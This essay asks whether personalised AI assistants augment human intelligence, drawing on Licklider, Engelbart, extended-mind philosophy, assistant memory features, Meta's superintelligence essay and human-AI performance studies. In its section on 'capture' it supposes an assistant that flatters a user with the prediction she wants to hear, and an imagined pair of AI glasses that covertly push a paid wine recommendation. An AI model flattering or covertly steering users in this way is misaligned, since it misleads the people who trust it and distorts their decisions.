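# Can personalised AI assistance count as augmenting human intelligence?

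## What augmenting intelligence means and what personalised assistants do

Intelligence augmentation means using tools and methods to make people better at thinking. Old examples such as written numbers, long division and the card index let people work through problems they could not hold in their heads. Around 1960 a few American researchers proposed using computers for the same purpose. Computers then mostly worked through problems that were already fully specified, but these researchers wanted machines that could help people while they were still working out what the problem was.

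Their idea has become topical again with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which converse in ordinary language, store information about each user and tailor their answers to that person. Such an assistant can help someone think, but it can also think for them or steer what they think, and people disagree about where this help stops being augmentation.

### Licklider and Engelbart

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) drew on a record he had tried to keep of his working time in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise, he spent several hours converting their figures, because no two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same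 way. The comparison itself then took a few seconds. Licklider had studied only himself, and he hoped he was not typical. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he had been choosing problems largely by how much clerical work they involved.

He therefore proposed a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while the computer would retrieve information, calculate, plot and simulate. He contrasted this with the large automated systems of his day, in which machines had replaced most of the operators and the few who remained did whatever engineers had not managed to automate. He thought those operators were there more to help the machines than to get help from them.

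Licklider's admirers sometimes forget that he hedged the proposal. He said people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines would one day do most thinking better than people. The partnership would fill the time until then, which he guessed at 15 years, or perhaps 10 or 500. His term "symbiosis" is also awkward, because he took it from the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other.

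Current assistants propose hypotheses and evaluate options, which he had reserved for people. They also look things up in the same conversation. Checking that an assistant does only clerical work can therefore no longer settle whether it augments its user.

Most later writers start from the definition that Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, an October 1962 report for the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Engelbart defined augmenting human intellect as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation ...". By increased capability he meant a "mixture" of faster or better comprehension, some useful grasp of situations that had been too complex before, faster or better solutions, and solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble. He gave no rule for the proportions, so, taken literally,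 the mixture could consist almost wholly of solutions, with very little comprehension.

That gap is why people with opposed views can all cite Engelbart in support. Those who care about results can point to his claim that the added intelligence belongs to a whole system, which he called H-LAM/T, made up of a human and the language, artifacts and methodology in which that human is trained. He said explicitly that he did not mean to raise anyone's native intelligence. On this reading, a person with a good computer is a more intelligent system than the person alone, regardless of what happens in the person's own mind.

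But Engelbart also thought that the tools people have for writing down and rearranging symbols affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. He illustrated this by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing with it was slower, less precise and more tiring, and anyone who hurried had to write larger. He argued that a civilisation with no better pencil would have kept fewer records, attempted fewer long calculations and ended up with different concepts. The brick shows that a clumsy tool slows writing, but the claim about a civilisation's concepts is conjecture, and Engelbart presented it as a hypothesis.

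Engelbart's report also suits readers who want the user to stay in charge, because the system it describes exists to develop the human's comprehension and pursue the human's goals. He compares the intellectual worker to a mechanic, who has to know what his tools can do, which is about as close as he comes to asking that a tool be intelligible.

Engelbart's best-known illustration is an architect working at a large screen with a computer he calls the "clerk". The architect sketches an excavation into a hillside, enters floors and walls, moves the whole structure about five feet, and looks at it from the road. The clerk redraws the scene each time and calculates that one window will throw strong sunlight onto the roadway between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about the window. The clerk stores his lists and drawings, but in the story it never builds a profile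 of him or predicts which house he would be happy with.

### How an assistant adapts to its user

Today's assistants do form a picture of the user. Personalisation means adapting an assistant's answers to one user. The user model is whatever the assistant represents about that user's knowledge, traits and aims, whether written in a file or implicit. The product built around the language model stores text about the user and adds the relevant pieces to what the model reads before it answers, because the model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next.

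The simplest such text is a saved memory, a short note that the assistant writes at the user's request or unprompted. ChatGPT's first memory feature, which OpenAI launched in April 2024, worked this way. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post about its newer memory system, the first feature relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The notes also went out of date, so the assistant might still recommend a takeaway in Singapore weeks after the trip.

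Assistants can also search old conversations. When someone asks Claude what they discussed about a subject last month, the product finds the relevant passages and passes them to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. According to *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a help page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, the user sees the search as a step in the chat and gets links to the conversations that the answer refers to.

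A written profile goes further because it covers the person, not just a subject. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has had a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, that goes through many conversations and keeps an up-to-date description of the user without being asked. The 2026 version revises its notes as time passes, changing "going to Singapore" to "went to Singapore". Claude saves separate topics during the chat, such as the user's role, projects, working style and the people in their life. WAM (2026) reported in November, in *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary*, that Google's assistant, Gemini, sorts what it has kept under headings that include important relationships, professional background and lifestyle.

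Much of a user model is inferred. OpenAI wants its memory system to catch "implicit preferences", so that a user who mentions living near San Francisco, for example, will from then on get local suggestions without asking for them. Assistants also make inferences during a conversation. Even with memory switched off, a question in a specialist's vocabulary will tend to get a specialist's answer, and what the assistant has inferred about the user may exist only in the network's internal activity, which no settings page displays. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026), an essay critical of how companies advertise memory, describes a stored profile as "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". Gaertner offers no measurement to support this, but the description fits a summary that a program composes from a user's passing remarks.

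Users can inspect and correct much of what these assistants remember about them. Claude's users can read, edit and delete each stored topic. By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, which protects privacy but leaves gaps in the profile. If someone lives where they do because of a medical condition, their profile would probably omit the reason. ChatGPT shows a summary that the user can correct and, under some answers, a list of the chats, files or emails that contributed. However, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may omit details, and the list may not show every factor that shaped a response.

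In an OpenAI demonstration of ChatGPT's memory, a diver asks what to buy to use automatic flash underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a general guide, which includes the rule that the camera, housing and flash unit must all be compatible. OpenAI faults that answer for leaving the user to do complicated compatibility checks. With memory, ChatGPT uses its record of the diver's equipment to name the part to buy, and adds that probably no single part will work with both kinds of flash unit the diver owns.

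The personalised answer is clearly better for getting the right part. A diver given the general answer would have more work to do, but might also learn a rule that applies to the next purchase. OpenAI evaluates its memory system on whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, respects preferences and stays up to date. These criteria are all properties of the answer, and they don't include whether the user understands the subject better. Leaving that out seems fair enough for a shopping question, but less obviously fair for a question about how to live.

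### Augmentation, replacement and capture

Suppose a woman is weighing a job offer in another city. For two years she has talked to the same assistant about her work, her flat, her sister's children, and a bad winter soon after she moved to her current town. Her present employer has made a counter-offer. She asks the assistant what to do, and it compares the two offers, predicts that she would regret moving, and drafts a letter declining the new job.

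Augmentation is help that makes a person's own thinking more capable, though people disagree about exactly what that requires. The comparison of the offers is a good candidate for augmentation. Suppose it shows that rent in the new city would take up most of the higher salary, and that the two jobs differ much more in what she would learn than in what she would earn. If she follows the reasoning and realises that she had been giving the salary too much weight, she is thinking about her choice better than she was before.

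In replacement, the assistant does the thinking and the person only receives or passes on the result. Whether the letter is an example depends on whether she has already made up her mind. If she has, drafting it is the sort of clerical work that Licklider wanted to hand to machines, and the decision is still entirely hers. If she hasn't, and she sends the letter because it is there and reads well, the assistant has made the decision for her.

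Capture is when the assistant steers a person's beliefs, values or choices towards ends that are not the person's own. It can happen without anyone intending it. The prediction that she would regret moving could rest on good evidence: perhaps she has mentioned many times that new places make her lonely, and has forgotten how often. It could rest on a few remarks from that one bad winter, which the memory system kept without weighing them against two contented summers. Or the assistant may have acquired a tendency in training to give answers that users welcome, and she asked on an evening when she was frightened of moving and wanted to hear that she could stay. In that last case, the prediction serves to win her approval at the expense of the life she wants, which is capture even though nobody at the company cares where she lives. A prediction based on stale remarks is a mistake rather than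 capture, but she would have trouble telling the two apart.

The words on her screen could be identical in all of these versions, so a transcript alone cannot show whether the assistant augmented her thinking, replaced it or captured it. To tell, someone would need to know what she did with the answer and what produced it. A single conversation can also contain all three, and one can lead to another. After following and checking the comparison, she may trust the prediction more than its evidence deserves, and by the time she reaches the letter she may feel that she has already decided.

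### Four views and three questions

What would have to be true of this conversation for it to count, on balance, as augmentation?

On the most permissive view, the woman and her assistant need only decide better together than she would alone. This view can draw on the philosophical thesis of the "extended mind", according to which a notebook or a device can be part of a person's thinking. A more demanding view is that her own thinking has to change, ideally through new concepts that she can use in her next decision. Some writers call this "cognitive transformation". Others say the assistant must be intelligible to her, so that she can tell what it is aiming at, why it predicted regret and what it assumes about her. And some hold that the assistant may inform her and argue with her, but she must weigh the job against the city herself.

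These positions would be closer together if people agreed on the answers to three questions. One is whether people lose abilities they need when the assistant does the work. If ten years of such help left the woman unable to weigh a choice like this by herself, the good decisions she and the assistant made together would seem less worthwhile. If she lost no ability she needs, it would seem excessive to insist that her own thinking change.

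Another question is whether users can see an assistant's goals and reasoning at all. If an assistant must be intelligible to count as augmenting intelligence, possibly no current assistant does, and the reasons an assistant gives a user may not be the ones that produced its answer.

A personalised explanation may persuade the user without helping her understand. After two years of conversations, the assistant can predict fairly well which reasons will move her. It can use this to choose an explanation that makes the matter clear to her, or one that gets her to agree. If she cannot tell which she has been given, her role as the judge is worth less than it appears.

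## The view that a more capable person-and-assistant pair is enough

People have always used external aids to think. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) list calculators for arithmetic, satellite navigation for finding the way and the internet for storing and looking up information. They add that people who welcome such aids often worry about what the aids do to their minds. On the most permissive view of augmentation, we should judge a person with a personalised assistant as we judge an accountant with a spreadsheet, by the work they produce together. What counts is how well the woman with the job offer decides with the assistant's help, whichever of them did the work.

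A defender of this view has to explain why the added capability belongs to the person. Hiring a good lawyer gets someone better results in court but does not make them better at law. The best-known answer comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that some things outside a person's head are parts of that person's mind.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, start with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape mentally takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about a third of that, including the time to choose the button, and players often press it just to see whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player whose brain implant turns shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would call what the implant does thinking. If so, Clark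 and Chalmers ask why the button should be different merely because it is outside the skull.

Their answer, now known as the parity principle, is that a part of the world is part of the thinking if it works as a process we would not hesitate to call thinking had it happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs with a story about two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he carries everywhere. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, they conclude that Otto also believed it before he looked.

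Otto would do worse without his notebook, and Clark and Chalmers compare taking it away to removing part of a brain. This comparison is the permissive view's best reply to anyone who wants to test users without their assistants. Such a test would usefully show what is left after an injury, but not how capable the person was before it.

Even if an assistant is part of the user's mind, someone still has to show that it makes that mind better. Clark and Chalmers also describe a Twin Otto, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. His notebook is as much a part of his mind as Otto's is, but it sends him to the wrong street.

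### Whether an assistant meets the conditions

Clark and Chalmers did not think that every convenient source of information is part of the mind. *The Extended Mind* identifies four features of Otto's use of his notebook. He rarely acts on a matter the notebook covers without consulting it, he can get at the information easily, he automatically accepts what he reads, and each entry is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail on several of these counts for most people, but thought certain files on someone's own computer might pass.

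A personalised assistant can pass the test of constant use. The woman has consulted hers for two years and would hardly decide about the job without it. An assistant that someone opens twice a month would fail. However, the notebook Otto consults on Friday is the same one he filled in on Monday, whereas a company can replace the model behind an assistant or the system that manages its memory. The woman may then be consulting something rather different under the same name.

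The woman can reach her assistant by phone about as easily as she could reach a notebook, but particular pieces of information are harder to retrieve. Otto can turn to the page he needs, whereas her assistant composes a new answer each time she asks, and that answer may differ from last week's. She can read a summary of the assistant's memory, but the summary may be incomplete.

A user who checks the assistant's claims and sometimes overrules it fails the requirement of automatic endorsement, so a user who accepts whatever it tells her has the better claim to an extended mind. This result is odd but tolerable for memory, since Inga doesn't check her recollection of the street either, and much harder to accept for advice about whether to move to another city.

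A note that the woman asked the assistant to save meets the requirement of past endorsement. A profile that a background process wrote from her chats meets it only if she has read and approved it. The prediction that she would regret moving cannot meet it, because it didn't exist until she asked for it. Clark and Chalmers concede that this condition is arguable, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with their memories. But without the condition, if she accepts what the assistant tells her and can always get its answer easily, it is hard to deny that she believed she would regret moving before she ever asked.

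The assistant's saved notes could therefore reasonably count as part of her memory, while its advice is more like a conversation with somebody else. But Clark and Chalmers allow that other people might also hold some of a person's beliefs. One partner in an unusually interdependent couple might hold some of the other's, and a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a regular customer's beliefs about which meals he likes. Such cases depend on a high degree of trust, reliance and access.

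A defender can also return to the Tetris example, because the four conditions concern stored beliefs, whereas the parity principle covers processes such as turning a shape. If the woman had compared the salaries and rents in her head, everyone would have called it thinking, so by the parity principle the comparison on her screen is part of her thinking too. Taken on its own, this argument proves too much, because it implies that an assistant could never replace anyone's thinking. Whatever it worked out for her would count as her own thought.

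Clark and Chalmers avoid that conclusion by describing a two-way interaction, in which the person and the aid together control what happens. A Tetris player, for example, turns the shape, looks, and turns it again. The woman is doing something similar if she doubts the rent figure, corrects it and asks for the comparison again, but not if she copies out a finished letter.

### Clark's later position

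Later defenders of the extended mind relied less on the similarity between what happens inside and outside the head. According to *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, Clark and the philosopher Robert Wilson stressed hybrid processes in which the internal and external parts are very different but fit together closely. This version of the view suits AI assistants, which don't work much like human memory and would be less useful if they did.

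Clark discussed these assistants in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), a short paper in *Nature Communications*. He argues that humans by nature build thinking systems that include non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people see the threats and promises of AI. He does not assume that every technology improves the mind. In an interview for Dropbox's blog, he said he was keen to understand how technologies enhance minds or fail to, and that after more than 30 years he still found the principles "remarkably elusive".

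Others who start from extended cognition worry more openly that AI could replace human thinking. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) argue that generative AI may make students passive learners who do less of the thinking. So someone can accept that minds extend into notebooks and computers and still reject the permissive view of augmentation.

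### Being connected to a mind and being part of it

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argued against Clark and Chalmers that a thing does not become part of a person's mind just because her thinking depends on it and constantly interacts with it. A singer in a church constantly adjusts to the echo and would sound worse in a carpeted room, but the church walls are not part of her voice.

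Clark and Chalmers can reasonably reply that their argument rested on Otto's notebook doing the job of memory, not on interaction alone. Anyone who treats Otto and Inga differently must point to a difference other than location, and they consider several in *The Extended Mind*. Otto might lose his notebook, but Inga might also lose access to her memories when drunk. Otto has to read his information off a page, but they see no reason why the way retrieval feels should determine whether the information is a belief. Their reply seems right for saved notes but is less convincing for an assistant's advice, because no part of Inga's memory resembles a system that produces new recommendations.

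A defender could also drop the claim that the assistant is part of the person's mind. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, theorists of "embedded" cognition deny that parts of the environment are literally parts of anyone's mind. A defender could agree with them and still hold that the person and the assistant are more capable together, much as Engelbart located the added intelligence in the whole system of human and tools. But this brings back the problem of the lawyer, because if the assistant is only something the woman uses, the quality of its advice is no more hers than her lawyer's skill is.

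A further question is whether the person or the assistant is at the centre of the pair. Clark has held that human thinking remains centred on the human organism even when it extends beyond it. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this assumption and describes the reverse arrangement, in which a machine's processing extends into a person. If the woman supplies facts about her life when the assistant asks for them, then sends the letter it has written, her position is roughly that of the leftover operators Licklider noticed in the automated systems of the 1950s, though the pair might still reach excellent decisions.

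### Trusting an assistant that has aims

Otto's automatic trust in his notebook is fairly safe because the notebook has no goals. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the usual tests of trust, reliability and access assume a passive environment like this. They give the example of a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements to improve her play. She may feel entirely absorbed in the game, as if the racket were part of her arm, while it anticipates and alters her strokes at a scale she isn't fully aware of. Her feeling is therefore no evidence that the racket is responding only to her, though it would be some evidence if the racket were an ordinary one.

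Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the resulting kind of thinking "midtended", a blend of "intended" and "extended". It occurs when a generative system's interventions become part of how a person intentionally makes something, and the person keeps some sense of being its author. In their opening example, a colleague suggests a word, which an AI system could do all day. Someone at a conference wants to say that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but hard to read, and cannot find the word. The colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it as exactly what he meant.

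They distinguish this from conversation, in which each side contributes complete sentences or more, and they class most current exchanges with ChatGPT as conversation. The woman's discussion of the two offers would therefore be a conversation. If the assistant completed her sentences while she typed the letter, that would be midtended. Personalisation matters in both cases because it lets the system draw on more than the last few words, up to everything the person has ever written and read.

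The worrying case is a diner who wears AI glasses and hesitates over a long wine list. As he starts to order, a voice in his ear names a white wine that suits the fish, the hot day and his known tastes. The producer has paid for the mention. He might have chosen that wine anyway if he had noticed it, so he cannot easily tell whether he got help or an advertisement. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo add that a company could tune an assistant to a user's whole life and also to the company's own goals, without the user knowing. The wine example is imagined, and they do not claim that any current product works like this.

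One reply is that brains are vulnerable too. Clark and Chalmers note that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, but she still has her belief about the museum despite that possibility. This answers the objection that an assistant might conceivably be steering its user, but it doesn't help much if steering is part of how the product normally works.

A better reply is to define capability by the person's own ends. Glasses that reliably get the diner the wine a producer wants to sell make him worse at getting the wine he wants, so capture fails the permissive test without any extra condition. But the test then needs an independent account of what he wants, and an assistant that influences his tastes can change the standard by which it is judged.

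The extended mind thesis at least strengthens the complaint against capture. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may in some cases have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. If the glasses are part of the diner's mind, the paid mention is worse than misleading advertising, though he still wouldn't notice it.

### Meta's personal superintelligence

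The technology industry has its own version of the permissive view. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, published *Personal Superintelligence*, a statement of the company's plans for AI that surpasses human abilities. He promised everyone a system that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them", and contrasted this with what he described as other companies' plan to automate all valuable work.

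Zuckerberg expanded on the promise in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He predicts that the main contribution of superintelligence will be "invention, not automation", and that each person will become more capable of shaping the future. Everyone would have an agent that works day and night on their health, career, finances and relationships. His agent monitors his sleep and comments on his training. Each weekend it also plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter, orders the ingredients and makes suggestions while they bake. His daughter, who is eight, can make videos in an evening that he says would once have taken him months, if he could have made them at all.

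He never defines "capable". His daughter may understand more about making videos than he did at her age, or she may just make more of them. He also promises everyone a patient personal tutor, which suggests that he wants people to learn as well as get things done, but he doesn't discuss what an agent should do when the quickest way to a result teaches its user nothing. His thought experiment about the law has the same gap. He argues that justice would be fairer if everybody had a superintelligent lawyer, which is quite possibly true, but the clients could get that benefit without knowing any law.

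"Goals" is just as vague. Meta defines alignment as ensuring that an agent shares a person's goals and values, not the company's, within legal and safety limits. But a person's goals can conflict. The woman with the job offer wants to learn more at work and does not want to be lonely. The essay does not explain how an agent should find out which matters more to her, or whether it should try to change her mind.

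Zuckerberg's argument that the problem will solve itself is weak. He reasons that people will not adopt agents they distrust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising them, the companies must have solved alignment with individuals' interests. Widespread trust in an agent does not show that it serves its users' interests. Scrutiny by billions of users would help if they could detect steering, but in the wine example the steering works because the diner trusts his glasses and sees nothing wrong.

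PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that Zuckerberg omits advertising, the business that pays for Meta's computing. He does promise a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information, but private advice can still serve someone else's ends. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* went further, describing such an intimate agent as a machine for harvesting data and creating dependency. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, who said that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment". Zuckerberg and these critics are all making predictions about a product that Meta has mostly yet to deliver.

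### Whether pairs do better in practice

The permissive view is useful only if people perform better with AI. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

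Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 per cent of cases correctly, an AI system diagnoses 85 per cent, and the doctor using the system diagnoses 80 per cent. Researchers in this field call the doctor's ten-point gain "human augmentation", even though the AI would have done better alone. They reserve "synergy" for pairs that outperform both the person and the AI working alone. This use of "augmentation" assumes the permissive view, since a doctor would count as augmented even if she copied every answer from the system.

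Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis in October 2026 for generative AI only, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. It covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the pairs scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The 2024 figures were a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23, so the pattern is much the same for generative AI.

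Results varied so widely between experiments that these averages are a poor guide to any particular use. The shortfall is based on a small share of the results, which may not be typical. The AI agents could also have misread papers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 by hand at each stage. They found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, an arrangement Licklider favoured, but experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too.

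The gain over people working alone supports the permissive view. The shortfall is a problem for it, because if only performance counts and the AI performs best by itself, it makes sense to leave the person out. A defender can reply that, although an AI system can classify an image without the doctor, the woman can't be left out of a choice like hers, because the system cannot pick the right job for her without knowing what she wants.

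One likely reason pairs fall short is that people do not know when to trust the machine, so they accept some bad suggestions and overrule some good ones. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 370 results from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no feedback on which answers were right.

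When participants received both the AI's explanations and feedback on the correct answers, pairs tended to beat the better partner working alone by about 0.3 standard deviations. When they received explanations without feedback, pairs fell short by about the same amount. The evidence for the first finding is thin because only 24 results involved both explanations and feedback, the margin of error includes zero, and none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback. Berger and colleagues ask for experiments that do.

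If they are right, the woman is in a poor position, because if she declines the job she will never get feedback on how life in the other city would have gone. An explanation of why she would regret moving is also the kind of help that was associated with worse results when nobody could check it. However, a session of 30 trials is not much like two years with an assistant that remembers her, and most of these experiments set tasks with a measurable result. They also don't show whether people keep their skills afterwards.

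### The job offer

On the permissive view, the comparison of the two offers augments the woman's intelligence if it leads her to a better decision than she would have reached alone, even if she couldn't repeat the reasoning a month later. The prediction of regret also counts as augmentation if it is accurate. If it is based on outdated remarks or flattery, she may well decide worse than she would have alone, and then it doesn't count, provided that "worse" means worse for the life she wants.

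The letter is a harder case for this view. She might send it because it reads well, before she has made up her mind, and staying might turn out to be the better choice. Judged by the result, this would be augmentation, even though she never weighed the offers. A defender reluctant to accept that can appeal to the two-way interaction in Tetris and deny that she and the assistant were thinking together when she sent the letter. But then her contribution matters as well as the result, so a more capable pair is no longer quite enough.

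## The view that the person's own thinking must change

If the woman's own contribution matters, perhaps that is because good help should leave her thinking differently. On this view, an assistant augments a person's intelligence only if it changes how that person thinks. Someone who learned long division at school, for example, can still use it without help, and knowing it affects which problems she is willing to tackle. Good advice that doesn't change how the woman thinks is a good service, like the lawyer's, but it doesn't augment her intelligence.

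### Outsourcing and transformation

Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen set out the best-known version of this view in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), written before today's conversational assistants existed. They contrast two ideas of what computers are for. In the first, which they call outsourcing cognition, people ask the computer for answers, such as a temperature forecast for Tokyo or the best move in a game of Go. In the second, which they call cognitive transformation, the computer gives people new concepts and operations to think with, as algebra and maps did. They think cognitive transformation is the more profound kind of augmentation.

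On this view, the criterion is whether users internalise a tool's operations as elements of their own thought. For example, a practised user of the image editor Photoshop, looking at a picture, thinks of applying the clone stamp, which copies one part of an image over another, to a particular layer. Nobody could have had that thought before such programs existed.

The complexity scientist David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, had made a similar distinction in a 2016 essay for the magazine Nautilus. Expert users of the abacus can eventually put it away and calculate with a mental picture of the beads. Krakauer calls the abacus, the slide rule and maps complementary cognitive artifacts. He calls calculators and satellite navigation competitive artifacts. People can do more with them, but without them "we are no better than when we started". He also puts machine learning systems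 in this group.

People often cite the two essays together, but their tests can give different results. Krakauer's test is whether the person keeps the skill without the tool. Carter and Nielsen's is whether the person can have thoughts she could not have had before, even if she needs the tool to act on them. Someone who has learned to think in terms of Photoshop's clone stamp still needs Photoshop to apply it, so Photoshop passes Carter and Nielsen's test and probably fails Krakauer's.

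### What a designer learns from the font tool

Carter and Nielsen's main example is a tool for designing typefaces. A designer gives it a letter, and the tool makes the letter bolder, more slanted or narrower.

A 64-by-64-pixel image of a letter contains 4,096 values, one for each pixel. The tool uses a neural network, trained on more than 50,000 fonts, that produces all 4,096 values from 40 numbers, called latent variables. Each set of 40 numbers, or latent vector, gives a different font. Forty numbers are enough because real letters have a lot in common, and most arrangements of 4,096 pixels are not letters.

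To find out what boldness amounts to in these 40 numbers, the tool takes some bold fonts and averages their latent vectors, then does the same for some fonts that aren't bold. Subtracting one average from the other gives the "bolding vector":

bolding vector = average of the bold fonts − average of the non-bold fonts

To embolden a new font, the tool adds some of this vector to the font's own:

bolder font = original font + amount × bolding vector

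If one of the 40 numbers averages 0.8 in the bold fonts and 0.2 in the others, the bolding vector has 0.6 in that position, and a designer who asks for half the effect adds 0.3 to that number. (In Carter and Nielsen's model the addition is slightly more complicated, because all the vectors must keep the same length.) The network then turns the 40 new numbers back into pixels. Users can make their own operations the same way. For example, if they drag five to ten fonts with serifs into one box and five to ten without into another, they get a control for adding or removing serifs.

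The tool gives better results than simply adding pixels around the edges, which would soon fill the hole in a capital A. It moves the crossbar down and thickens the strokes more slowly on the inside than on the outside, so the hole stays open. Professional designers often do this too, because it keeps the letter legible. The network learned this rule from the fonts it was trained on, without anyone programming it.

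A designer who uses the tool for a while may start to think of boldness or "serifness" as something she can turn up, turn down and combine. That is a new operation in Carter and Nielsen's sense. However, the tool never displays the rule about the hole in the A. She might notice it after watching the crossbar move in enough letters, or she might get legible letters without knowing why. Carter and Nielsen acknowledge that such principles are "merely implicit in the model" and hope future systems will make them explicit.

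So the user outsources the most expert part of the job to the tool, even though Carter and Nielsen offer the tool as an example of transformation. The tool can also pass on mistakes. Carter and Nielsen cite work on a similar tool for faces, in which adding a smile made the face look more feminine because women smiled more often than men in the training pictures. A user might learn that association along with the operation. Carter and Nielsen did not test whether designers thought differently after using the font tool, so their example shows how transformation might work but is not evidence that it happened.

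### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Better evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many of AlphaZero's internal representations correspond to concepts people already use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

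In their study, a concept is a direction in the network's internal activity, as boldness was a direction among the 40 latent variables. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it rated best with inferior ones, and looked for a vector that would give the best one a higher score at every step. Where a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they looked for a lower score. They preferred vectors with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information. They used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves, because those positions were more likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

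This produced a large number of candidates, many of them familiar or useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages. They first checked whether each concept could be taught to a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. If a concept was worth teaching, the student should learn more from its examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

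They then tested each remaining vector for novelty by trying to reconstruct it, first from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns fit better, which removed another 27.1 per cent and left fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates. This measures novelty indirectly, because it depends on how AlphaZero's network represents human games. The researchers accept that a concept they call new may be closely related to known ones.

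The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them first tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which one a puzzle illustrated. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

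| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn exposes Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster, who called the idea "clever", had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and solved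 two of four new ones after it.

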